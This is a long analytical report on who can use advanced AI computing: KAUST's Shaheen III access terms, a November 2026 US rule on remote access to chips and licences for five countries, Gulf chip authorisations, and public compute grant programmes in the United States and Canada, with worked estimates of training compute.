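Both systems are closed to military, national security and intelligence work. The terms also prohibit work on weapons and their specially designed parts, on missiles and drones that could carry them, and on certain nuclear facilities. It is not always obvious whether a project is allowed. Combustion simulation is on the list of permitted research, but the same code might help someone design a rocket engine, in which case the project's purpose would matter more than its field.

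Three groups may have access to the supercomputer. The first is authorised KAUST students, faculty and staff. The second is organisations from Computer Tier 1 and Tier 3 countries "and respective nationals". These two tiers survive from the US computer controls of the 1990s and together cover most of the world. China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia are in Tier 3. The third group is any other organisations that the US government names in an export licence.

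The Consolidated Screening List, which combines several American lists of sanctioned or restricted people and organisations, applies to everyone. KAUST cannot admit anyone on it, except organisations that appear only in the part called the Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS has been unable to confirm. KAUST's Research Computing Allocation Committee can admit those organisations if the university's lawyers agree. KAUST can also turn away people who are not on any list if it finds that they support military or intelligence work.

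These terms were mostly looser than the ones they replaced. In March, KAUST (2024) had limited both Shaheen III and Ibex to a shorter list of fields and had made no exception for the Unverified List. But the October version added military work to the prohibitions. Neither version sets an export-related limit on a project's computing time. TPP determines whether a machine needs a licence, but the conditions in these documents restrict who may use it and for what purposes.

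### Three applicants

A doctoral student from China who is enrolled at KAUST should be able to use both systems after passing the screening, since the terms set no nationality condition for authorised students. The terms do not settle whether it matters if the student's previous university is on an American list. An Iranian student's position is less clear. The appendix puts Iran, Cuba, North Korea and Syria under a separate heading, but no clause mentions that heading, and the terms do not define "authorised".

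The tiers are no obstacle for a partner at a Kenyan university because Kenya is in Tier 1, but the paperwork is considerable. According to KAUST's *Apply for Access*, the university must sign an agreement with the supercomputing laboratory before the lead researcher submits a project and each outside user uploads a copy of a passport. Applicants for the CPU part of Shaheen III must also give the citizenship of every user and outside collaborator on KAUST's *Production Project Proposal Shaheen III CPU* (2025). Laboratory staff check whether the software is ready, and then scientists in the field review the proposal. A Kenyan group would also need the committee's approval to use Ibex's GPUs. It could not use Orix at all, and neither could its KAUST partners for the joint project.

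The phrase "respective nationals" could mean either that a Kenyan university may bring only citizens of permitted countries, or that a permitted organisation may bring any of its staff. A Syrian scientist working in Nairobi would qualify only on the second reading. The appendix also omits the United States and Canada. KAUST surely does not mean to exclude Americans, and it probably copied the tiers from a regulation about exports from the United States.

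Visiting company researchers count as outsiders even while on campus. To use the processor part, they need an approved agreement between KAUST and their employer. To use Ibex, they need either a KAUST account or the committee's approval. An employee of a listed company such as Huawei cannot get access, because the committee may make exceptions only for the Unverified List. The terms do not address unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies. Commercial research is possible, since the permitted fields include industrial and economic development, but applicants must disclose any agreement that restricts publication.

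### Foreign students on American campuses

An American university that buys an H100 cluster for its own campus exports nothing, so the purchase places no export licence conditions on the cluster's users. Foreign students can use it too, because the deemed-export rule covers only the know-how for developing or making the chips.

Under the fundamental research exclusion, a Chinese doctoral student in an American laboratory that designs AI chips can normally work on the laboratory's own designs, as long as the group intends to publish its results. Restricting the student's access would achieve little, because anyone will soon be able to read those results.

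However, the exclusion does not cover confidential design files that a chip company lends the laboratory, so the university would have to get a licence or keep the files from the student. The university could also lose the exclusion if a sponsor has the right to block publication, and KAUST asks about such agreements on its application form.

American universities want to keep this system. COGR, an association of more than 220 research universities and related institutes, commented on new controls for advanced technologies in its *Response to Interim Final Rule* (2024). It asked BIS to preserve the exclusion and thanked it for limiting the burden of the new rule. COGR's main worry was that a possible separate licensing policy for quantum technology would "unnecessarily muddy" the process. The letter does not discuss AI chips or describe any project that the controls had delayed, so it is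 better evidence of what universities value than of harm to their research.

The Chinese student therefore faces fewer checks on using an H100 cluster in the United States than at KAUST, although the American machine may be much larger. Citizenship matters in the United States when the student needs to see controlled designs, whereas KAUST asks about it even on the application to use the processor part of its supercomputer.

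### Humain and G42

In November 2025, days after KAUST announced that it owned its 2,800 chips, the US government authorised two Gulf companies to buy far more. Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, and G42 of the United Arab Emirates could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*. That is about 2 billion TPP per company, more than 40 times the total for the GPU part of Shaheen III and about two and a half times the quota that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have given a whole middle-group country. Both companies had to accept strict security and reporting requirements.

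Saudi Arabia launched Humain in May 2025, and the company had its authorisation within about six months, whereas KAUST had waited three years for a much smaller machine. The two cases are not fully comparable, because an authorisation is not a delivery and KAUST ordered its machine before the American government had settled its Gulf policy. But the size of the purchase clearly did not decide how quickly permission came. The approvals were part of agreements between governments, and Humain's coincided with a visit to Washington by the Saudi crown prince, who raised his country's investment pledge from $600 billion to $1 trillion. Past links with China were not a lasting obstacle either, since G42 had worked with China on vaccines and laboratory testing, as Kerr and colleagues reported in 2023.

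By the end of August 2026, Humain was serving customers from a system of AMD chips in Saudi Arabia, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that in October Humain announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing, including 50 for an unnamed American customer. Saudi universities might be able to rent some of the remaining capacity, but they would have to compete with commercial customers for it.

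## The November 2026 limit on remote access and the five added countries

Companies such as Humain rent out computing power over the internet. Renting gave Chinese companies a legal way to use chips they could not import. The United States restricted this on 19 November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires a seller to have a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau and other Country Group D:5 countries. Sellers also need a licence to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil.

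BIS issued the 132-page document as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

### Renting instead of buying

BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions on remote use also left cloud computing outside its export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Cloud customers received only the results of the computation. The gap mattered little until the 2022 chip limits, after which a Chinese company could not import an H100 but could send a training job to one in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls renting "a path of least resistance" for restricted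 companies.

A Chinese company could rent someone else's H100s in Malaysia without a licence, but it needed one to put its own there. Since 2023, companies with a Chinese parent had needed a licence to buy advanced chips, even for a data centre in a third country. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters wondered whether it had suspended this requirement too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that, according to guidance BIS issued in May 2026, the requirement still applied. In the same guidance, BIS told genuine data centre operators that they did not have to stop using the chips they had (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

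Many members of Congress wanted to restrict renting directly. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The Senate has not passed it.

BIS found a way to limit remote access without the bill. The November rule requires a licence for the hardware depending on who will use it remotely. The 2009 position still holds in a narrower form, because renting out a chip is still not an export in itself. The rule therefore applies only to data centres outside the United States. If a Chinese company rents chips in Texas, nobody has exported the hardware, so only the bill would cover the rental.

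### How the licence requirement works

A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is so, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. The data centre may be anywhere abroad, including in countries whose own buyers need no licence.

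The threshold applies to the computing power these customers can use, not to the size of the data centre. An operator with 100,000 H100s can rent 500 of them to a Chinese company without reaching the threshold.

Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing one system among several buildings. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS adds up computing power across linked data centres, meaning networked sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. The firm advises operators with several sites to check whether theirs count as linked, and to consider keeping the chips that serve Chinese customers separate. Two unlinked data centres would each have their own limit. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s in each and run two sets of experiments, but without fast links between the sites it could hardly use all 1,400 for one large training run.

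The requirement can also apply after delivery. Suppose a Thai operator buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shanghai. This counts as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if it never dealt with the original exporter. Putting the chips into a server made outside the United States does not remove the requirement, because BIS does not allow the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American parts.

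Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". An operator that ignores the deadline could therefore lose access to new chips.

| Date | Legal effect |
| --- | --- |
| 19 November 2026 | Both licence requirements take effect |
| 19 December 2026 | A 30-day exemption ends for certain shipments that were already on their way |
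| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Existing services above the limit need a licence |

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show someone, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security. An online retailer or social media company from China can therefore keep renting large numbers of chips for this purpose. But the same chips can train a language model, so the exemption depends on how the customer uses them, and a data centre operator may find that difficult to check.

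BIS reviews applications case by case when a foreign operator wants to rent chips to a Chinese company, with no presumption of denial. Oddly, the Chinese company still faces that presumption if it wants to own the same chips abroad.

### What 12 million TPP can train

At 40% of their peak, the 758 H100s that make up the limit perform:

758 × 0.4 × (989.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second

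In 90 days, that adds up to about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how long various amounts of training would take at this speed.

| Amount of training | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7-billion-parameter example | 8.4 × 10^22 | 3 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 127 days |
| 70-billion-parameter example | 6.3 × 10^24 | 243 days |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10^25 | 386 days |
| AI Diffusion Rule threshold for model weights | 10^26 | 10.6 years |

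The limit applies to capacity at any one time, not to total use. A company could rent 758 H100s for 90 days without anyone needing a licence. Renting 7,580 for nine days would provide the same amount of computing but put the data centre at ten times the limit.

BIS says the rule will undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. The limit would make it impractical to train today's largest models on rented chips without a licence. A company could still train a model like DeepSeek-V3 if it were willing to wait four months for each run, but it would have little room for failed attempts and would fall behind its competitors.

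With Nvidia's faster B300s, a customer would reach 12 million TPP with only about 214 chips.

The limit is low compared with other American rules. It is less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer in Switzerland import each year without a licence. The 10,000 H200s that ByteDance had by August 2026 under the policy on sales to China have about 13 times as much computing power as the limit allows.

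### Several customers, and universities

The rule leaves some doubt about whether a data centre with several Chinese customers should apply the limit to all of them combined or to each one separately. The rule's summary refers to "companies" from the restricted countries, which suggests a combined limit, but its background section refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests a separate limit for each. Law firms' summaries differ in the same way. The word "aggregate" in the threshold does not settle the question, because it could mean adding up the chips rather than the customers.

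A data centre might rent 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese customers. Together they would use 15.8 million TPP, which is above the limit, but each would use only 1.6 million. A separate limit for each customer would fit BIS's stated aim better, since ten companies with 100 chips each are no closer to training an advanced model than one such company is, but a combined limit would be harder to evade through front companies. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious operator will add its customers' usage together. Morrison Foerster lists how usage is aggregated as one of the main issues for industry to raise in its comments.

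The wording also affects universities. A Chinese university is not normally a company, but it is an entity headquartered in China, so the wording in the background section would cover it. An operator has strong reason to assume that the university is covered, because it could lose future chips if it guesses wrong.

If each customer has its own limit, Chinese universities will seldom reach it, because it is about 30 times the computing power of the 80 A100s that Tsinghua bought after the 2022 rule. If the limit is shared, a university may have to compete with the data centre's other Chinese customers for 758 chips. Operators would probably prefer a company that rents 700 chips for a year to a laboratory that needs 50 for a month.

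A researcher's nationality does not matter under this part of the rule. A Chinese doctoral student at a university in Singapore uses computing power that belongs to a Singaporean institution, so the student's work does not count towards the limit. Work by a researcher at the Singapore office of a Chinese company does count, because the office's ultimate parent is in China.

### Licences for the five countries

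The second part of the rule is simpler and much stricter for small buyers. It applies to any quantity of advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferred within those countries. A supplier needs a licence to send a university in São Paulo one server with eight H100s, and giving that server to another Brazilian university later could require a second licence. Chips already installed can stay in use.

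BIS appears to have removed the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed a number of that rule's licence exceptions, and names only the one for chip companies as kept. Older exceptions may still help buyers of weaker chips, and gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800 should remain free of the requirement.

For a public university in one of the five countries, the three sets of rules compare as follows:

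| Purchase | Before 19 November 2026 | AI Diffusion Rule, had BIS enforced it | Since 19 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 H100s | No licence in practice | No licence, but the seller notifies BIS | Licence |
| 10,000 H100s in a year | No licence in practice | Licence, counted towards the national quota | Licence, with no national quota |

A university laboratory would have been better off under the abandoned quotas, but a government planning a very large machine may be better off now because other buyers cannot use up its share.

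Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in all five countries. To qualify, they must file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A public university cannot qualify, but it can rent from an American cloud company that does.

The rule also affects some chip designers. Chip factories already had to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted AI chips unless evidence showed otherwise. BIS has now given designers in countries that need a licence fewer ways to overcome this presumption. A research group in Singapore might therefore find it harder to order an experimental processor from a factory in Taiwan if the processor is made with the most advanced manufacturing methods.

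### SEA-LION and Brazil's supercomputer

AI Singapore, a national programme based at the National University of Singapore, develops SEA-LION, a family of open-weight models for Southeast Asian languages. It trained the first version with 7 billion parameters, released in 2023, for about three weeks on 256 A100s rented from Amazon. Those chips have a combined TPP of about 1.3 million, or 81 H100-equivalents. Later versions are mostly adapted from foreign open-weight models, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Adapting them takes far less compute than pre-training.

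AI Singapore could do all of this again without a licence. Amazon is an American company, so it can bring chips to Singapore under the exemption and rent them out. The 12-million-TPP limit does not apply because the programme is not from a D:5 country. But if AI Singapore wanted to buy 256 H100s, or a Singaporean cloud company wanted to buy chips to compete with Amazon for the contract, the supplier would have to apply to BIS for a licence.

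Brazil's plans depend more on owning hardware. In July 2024 the government presented a national AI plan that proposed spending 23 billion reais by 2028. Its aims included language models in Portuguese and a supercomputer that would rank among the world's five most powerful. Alps was outside the top five when it opened that year, so a machine built from the same chips would have needed more of them to rank that high.

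Such a machine would still need the licence if it came from a European manufacturer but used Nvidia chips, because American rules also apply to shipments from other countries. A Brazilian computing centre would have to allow time for the licence in its tender and tell the supplier who would use the machine and for what. If it planned to share the machine with Chinese partners, it would also have to keep their access below 12 million TPP or ask for permission.

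How long this takes will depend largely on the presumption officials start from. KAUST waited three years for its chips despite a presumption of approval, although the licence probably caused only part of the delay. Even a one-year wait would matter to a public project with a fixed budget and an election partway through.

A Brazilian group could meanwhile rent computing power from an American cloud company, which might be enough to train one model. But Brazil would not get a machine that its own scientists control, which was one purpose of the plan, and the money would go to rent rather than to equipment and local engineers.

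### The choice of countries

BIS says the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there are more likely to end up with forbidden users. The best-known case behind this concern involves Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, says Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia.

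The Megaspeed case shows why officials might want licences. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, but Nvidia did not put it on its "no sell" list until June 2025. With a licence requirement, officials can ask before the chips leave the factory who will own and use them. They can also refuse a suspicious order without proving a crime.

One suspected case is weak evidence for choosing these five countries, though. It concerns Singapore and Malaysia and gives no reason to include Brazil. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticizes BIS for giving no country-by-country evidence of diversion and questions how much of the problem better enforcement of the existing rules could have solved. BIS may have intelligence that it cannot publish, but a Brazilian university cannot answer an accusation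 based on it.

Politics may have influenced the rule. The week before it was issued, Nvidia's chief executive resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, and the Treasury Secretary accused the Commerce Department of acting too late on the company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. Haste could explain some of the rule's loose wording.

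The Commerce Secretary may add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, a lower status in American export rules and other penalties.

### Reactions from Singapore, industry and China

Singapore responded by offering to cooperate. A government spokesperson defended the country as a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Two ministries said they were studying the details and talking to affected companies and American officials (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*). The digital development minister, Josephine Teo, was seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate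 businesses*).

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong went further and said Singapore could help the United States check how companies there use AI chips (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that by 18 November the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access. That agreement might lead to easier licences or an exemption. Singapore can offer help with checks in return, since its police had already joined American agents in checking Megaspeed's premises.

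The rule's statements about the legality of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers may be among its most worrying parts for operators. Morrison Foerster calls several of these statements by BIS "contestable". If BIS decides that some of those arrangements already needed a licence, operators might face penalties for services they thought were legal, though they could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions in their defence.

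Public research institutions have a different reason to object, which is that the rule favours American cloud companies over every local owner of chips, including universities and national computing centres with no history of diversion. The security argument for this is that BIS can supervise American companies more easily, but a university that runs a cluster on campus for its own staff and students is also fairly easy to inspect. An exception for such institutions, perhaps with a limit like the old 1,700 H100-equivalents, would free most academic buyers from the licence requirement while keeping large commercial orders under control.

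China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The rule also complicates the Chinese government's policy of having technology companies keep most of their H200s outside the mainland. Those companies now need American permission to own advanced chips abroad, and companies that rent chips to them need permission above the limit. That could push more of their work onto Huawei's chips, if Huawei can make enough of them.

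Other effects will depend on how companies behave. Some data centres may turn away all Chinese customers, including university groups far below the limit, because checking a customer's ownership costs more than the customer pays. Others may accept intermediaries with little checking. The rule covers indirect access and requires operators to investigate who owns their customers, but a company in a third country can rent chips and pass on access without moving any hardware across a border. Customs records would not capture this, so BIS would have to rely on operators' records or informants.

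## Computing grants in the United States and Canada

An American university needs no export licence to install H100s on its own campus, but few universities can afford enough of them to train a large model. Researchers in the United States and Canada can instead apply for free time on shared public machines. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds two of the main American programmes, ACCESS for research in any field and the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) for AI. The US Energy Department's INCITE programme awards very large amounts of time on its supercomputers. Canada runs one annual competition for most kinds of research computing.

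### ACCESS and its four levels

ACCESS requires a project leader to be a researcher or educator at a US organisation, at graduate-student level or above. Company researchers can apply if they are prepared to publish. A leader without a research grant can normally have only one research project.

At the three lower levels, ACCESS awards credits, which the leader exchanges for time on particular machines. ACCESS's *Use credits* gives the credit limits:

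| Level | Credit limit | Approximate H100-hours | Proposal | Who reviews it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explore | 400,000 | 3,000 | A paragraph | Computing centres |
| Discover | 1,500,000 | 11,250 | 1 page | Computing centres |
| Accelerate | 3,000,000 | 22,500 | 3 pages | Expert panel and computing centres |
| Maximize | Awarded in machine time, with no general limit | No general limit | 10 pages, plus performance data | Expert panel, twice a year |

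The H100 figures are estimates for DeltaAI, a University of Illinois cluster with 456 H100-class chips. According to Illinois Computes' *DeltaAI*, the university's researchers should use Explore or Discover if they need less than 11,250 H100-hours. If 11,250 hours corresponds to the Discover limit, as seems likely, an H100-hour uses about 133 credits. Other machines have different rates, and computing centres have been able to change their rates since March 2025, according to ACCESS.

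ACCESS issues half the credits at the start and the rest after a progress report, so an Accelerate project on DeltaAI begins with about 11,250 H100-hours. The limits also cover the whole life of a research grant, which may be several years. A grant that needs more than the Accelerate limit must go through Maximize, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*.

Small projects start quickly. *Leveraging National Supercomputing Resources for Research and Education* (Deems, 2026) reports that ACCESS approves 91% of projects and that a typical project in 2024 took about nine days from the request to the first use of a machine. Neither figure is a good guide to large requests, which go through a separate and slower process. Approval also does not guarantee time on a particular machine, because the centre that runs it can refuse if it is too busy.

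Maximize applications take much more work. The next window opens on 15 December 2026 and closes on 31 January 2027, for awards that start in April. According to ACCESS's *Prepare Requests*, a proposal can be rejected just for failing to describe the other computers the applicants can use, or just for failing to show how fast their program runs and how well it speeds up on more chips. For the most popular machines, applicants must run these speed tests on the machine itself, so a newcomer normally needs a smaller award first.

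The panel judges each Maximize request without considering how much computing time is available. If the recommended awards add up to far more time than the machines can supply, staff reduce them using a formula that cuts large awards more than small ones and favours work with NSF funding. These cuts are hard on groups pre-training a model, because a group that loses half the time for one training run has to train a smaller model or use less text. A group with a hundred small experiments, by contrast, can drop half of them and publish the rest.

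The awards that fund ACCESS end on 30 April 2027. ACCESS's *NSF ACO Meeting Agenda & Summary* (2026) records that NSF intends to fund key operations for one more year. A 12-month Maximize award that starts in April 2027 would fall almost entirely within that extra year.

### NAIRR

NSF launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and a group of companies. According to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a project must involve AI, finish within 12 months and make its results openly available. Every user has to work through an eligible organisation based in the United States, but only a few of the machines are restricted to US citizens.

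A Start-Up project provides a small, fixed amount of computing time on one machine for up to three months. Applicants fill in a form, can add a one-page description, and get an answer within two weeks. A full research project needs a three-page proposal and at least two reviewers. A committee with members from every computing provider then matches the successful projects to machines and may change the amount of computing time. Dahan and colleagues tell applicants to expect a decision within three months, but Deems says it usually takes six to eight weeks.

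NAIRR had no upper limit on full requests in July 2024, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. NAIRR provides only computing time, so applicants need other funding for staff.

*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a set of training slides for applicants, gives some idea of what a normal request looks like. One example rated excellent asks for 50,000 GPU-hours plus 25,000 hours on Intel's AI chips, which the group planned to divide among 200 training runs. A weaker example asks for 18,000 hours on servers with four A100s each, or 72,000 A100-hours. The machine it names has 48 A100s, so the project would have needed all of them for two months. The applicants cited earlier experiments of 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours but did not show how they got from those figures to 72,000.

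NAIRR's supply of GPUs is modest for a national programme. In January 2026 the federally supported machines listed by Dahan and colleagues had 1,360 H100s or Grace Hoppers across five computing centres. The Swiss supercomputer Alps has about eight times as many. NAIRR also has to share these machines. For example, ACCESS allocates most of the time on DeltaAI, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Allocations*.

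Companies also donate computing time, but this supply can be unreliable. Offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia's cloud service were on pause in January 2026. The cloud company Voltage Park announced in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) that it would donate a million H100-hours. That would be enough to train the 7-billion-parameter example 17 times, but less than a quarter of what the 70-billion-parameter example needs.

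By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. Examples in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* include a model trained on 134 million captioned images to identify farm pests, and a virtual environment that tests how well AI systems untie knots. NSF's account gives the numbers of teams and students that NAIRR has supported, but not the hours that researchers requested or were refused, so it is hard to tell how far demand exceeds supply.

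The same month, NSF established a NAIRR operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. It will coordinate the computing providers, run a single national website for applications, train and support users, and turn the successful parts of the pilot into a permanent service. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the award is worth $35 million over five years. The money pays for these services and does not add a large new machine. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own costs, a single run of the 70-billion-parameter example would cost $8.8 million, more than the centre's average funding of $7 million a year.

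### INCITE

The Energy Department gives its INCITE program up to 60% of the time on two of the world's largest supercomputers, Frontier in Tennessee and Aurora in Illinois. It chose 75 projects across science and engineering for 2026, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026).

INCITE's *call for proposals* for 2027 lists expected awards of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours on each machine. A node is one of the servers that make up the supercomputer. By the manufacturers' peak 16-bit speeds, a Frontier node, with four AMD chips, is equivalent to about 1.5 H100s, and an Aurora node, with six Intel chips, to about five. The low end of the range is therefore about 770,000 H100-hours on Frontier, or 34 times the estimated Accelerate limit, and about 2.5 million on Aurora.

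The range is an expectation, not a strict limit, but a group that wants more than 2 million node-hours has to explain the need in detail. INCITE has also become less suitable for smaller jobs because it no longer offers Polaris, a much smaller machine, according to INCITE (2026). The programme favours large requests because few other machines can run them.

A sister programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), caps how much computing time applicants can request. The DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* sets the maximum at 2 million node-hours on Frontier, a tenth of the programme's total on that machine. Officials do not review pre-proposals for more than that.

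### Canada's minimum request

Canada's competition has a firm minimum for GPU requests. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which runs the national machines with regional partners, measures GPU time in reference GPU units (RGUs), with faster chips counting as more units. In 2024 the Alliance raised the minimum request to 25 RGU-years, mainly to reduce the number of applications.

An H100 counts as 12.2 units. The Fir cluster near Vancouver, for instance, has 640 H100s and a capacity of 7,808 units. The minimum is therefore:

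25 ÷ 12.2 ≈ 2.05 H100s for a year, or about 18,000 H100-hours

This is nearly as much as ACCESS gives an Accelerate project over its full duration. A Canadian group that needs one H100 all year cannot enter the competition for GPU time.

Any researcher with an account can still run jobs on spare capacity without applying, although the Alliance does not promise any particular amount. Many groups reach or exceed the minimum this way. The Alliance advises them to keep jobs in the queue, accept longer waits and submit short jobs that need little hardware. That works for a student testing 50 small models, but it is a poor way to pre-train a larger model, which may need hundreds of chips at the same time for days.

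Demand for GPUs is far above supply:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPU capacity, in RGU-years | 6,164 | 19,475 |
| Requested | 23,990 | 43,862 |
| Awarded | 5,022 | 13,673 |
| Share of requests awarded | 21% | 31% |

New clusters tripled capacity in a year, but requests nearly doubled, so applicants still received less than a third of what they asked for. They received 84% of what they requested for ordinary processors.

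The Alliance awarded only 70% of its GPU capacity in 2025. Awarding all of it would have met 44% of requests but left very little for people without awards. The success rate is low partly because the Alliance keeps its machines open to newcomers.

### How Canada scales down requests

More than 100 volunteer academics score the new applications on scientific merit, feasibility and efficient use of the machines. Technical staff separately check whether the amount requested is reasonable. For GPUs, the Alliance then sets each award according to the score, the technical justification, and the group's previous GPU use, research area and size.

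The Alliance finds that applicants have trouble estimating their GPU needs and that GPUs are mostly "over-requested (and underutilized)". The 43,862 units therefore overstate how much computing researchers would have used, but the Alliance does not publish an estimate of the excess. It urges applicants to try the GPUs and talk to its staff before they apply.

Honest error is probably only part of the explanation. An applicant who knows that the average award is 31% of the request has a reason to ask for three times as much as the project needs. If many do this, the average falls further and the next applicants have to exaggerate more. Technical review and attention to previous use discourage this. A group that leaves much of its award unused will find it harder to justify the same request again. ACCESS may similarly reduce later awards to Maximize projects that leave a lot of time unused.

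### Which awards could train the example models

The smaller example model needs about 59,000 H100-hours and the larger one about 4.4 million.

| Award | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACCESS Accelerate | No, the limit covers about 38% of the run | No |
| ACCESS Maximize | Possible, as the run would take all of DeltaAI for 5 days | Unrealistic, as it would take all of DeltaAI for 13 months |
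| NAIRR Start-Up | Very unlikely, because the awards are small | No |
| NAIRR full project | Possible | Unrealistic on the usual machines |
| INCITE | Only as part of a much larger project | Possible, with about 870,000 node-hours on Aurora or 2.9 million on Frontier |
| Canadian competition | Possible, with 82 RGU-years | Unrealistic, with 6,160 RGU-years |

In the United States, the smaller model needs more than twice the estimated Accelerate limit, but on Frontier it would take only about 38,000 node-hours, less than a tenth of the smallest award INCITE expects to make. That leaves Maximize, a full NAIRR project or ALCC, where 38,000 node-hours is well below the maximum. A group can get the time, but it must first test its software and then wait for the review.

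In Canada the smaller model needs 82 RGU-years, more than three times the minimum request. If the Alliance granted the average 31% of that request, the group would get about 18,400 H100-hours and could not finish the run. To receive 82 RGU-years after an average cut, it would have to request about 260. At the Alliance's costing of C$1,167 per RGU-year, the run is worth about C$96,000.

Training the larger model would cost C$7.2 million on the same basis and use 45% of the GPU time that the Alliance awarded in 2025. It would take more than nine months even on the whole of Fir. A committee is unlikely to give one group that much when it has to turn down two thirds of what other groups request.

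INCITE is the most realistic public route to training a 70-billion-parameter model in either country. But an AI group has to compete with physicists, chemists and climate scientists for one of a few dozen awards. It also has to adapt its software to AMD or Intel chips, though most AI researchers are used to Nvidia's. The node-hour figures assume that training reaches 40% of the chips' peak speed, which could be hard on less familiar hardware, and a slower run would need more node-hours.

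NAIRR's "Deep Partnerships", in which selected groups work closely with one provider, may offer another route. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), an article by Granted, which sells grant-writing software, describes a partnership that gives teams access to thousands of Nvidia GB200 chips. Two thousand of them would have the computing power of roughly 4,500 H100s and could train the larger model in about 40 days. It is unclear whether any team could have that many to itself for that long.

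Computing time for fine-tuning is much easier to get. The first half of an Explore award, about 1,500 H100-hours, is normally more than enough to adapt an existing 7-billion-parameter model. A doctoral student in the United States can get this much time with a one-paragraph description and a letter from an adviser.

### The case for and against minimum requests

Canada's minimum saves time for reviewers, who are unpaid and can take almost as long to read a request for one H100 as a request for fifty. It also keeps awards useful, because the Alliance gives award holders priority over other users in the queue, and that priority would help less if more users had it.

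The saving so far looks small. Applications fell from 707 in 2023 to 670 in 2024, then rose to 702 in 2025. The higher minimum may have prevented some applications, but it has not stopped their number from growing.

ACCESS also saves reviewers' time, but does so by accepting small requests with very little paperwork. The computing centres just check that the project suits the machine. Canada's spare capacity involves even less paperwork, since nobody has to apply. The difference matters most to someone with a deadline, because an American student with an Explore award knows how many hours are available, while a Canadian student without an award depends on how busy the machines are that month.

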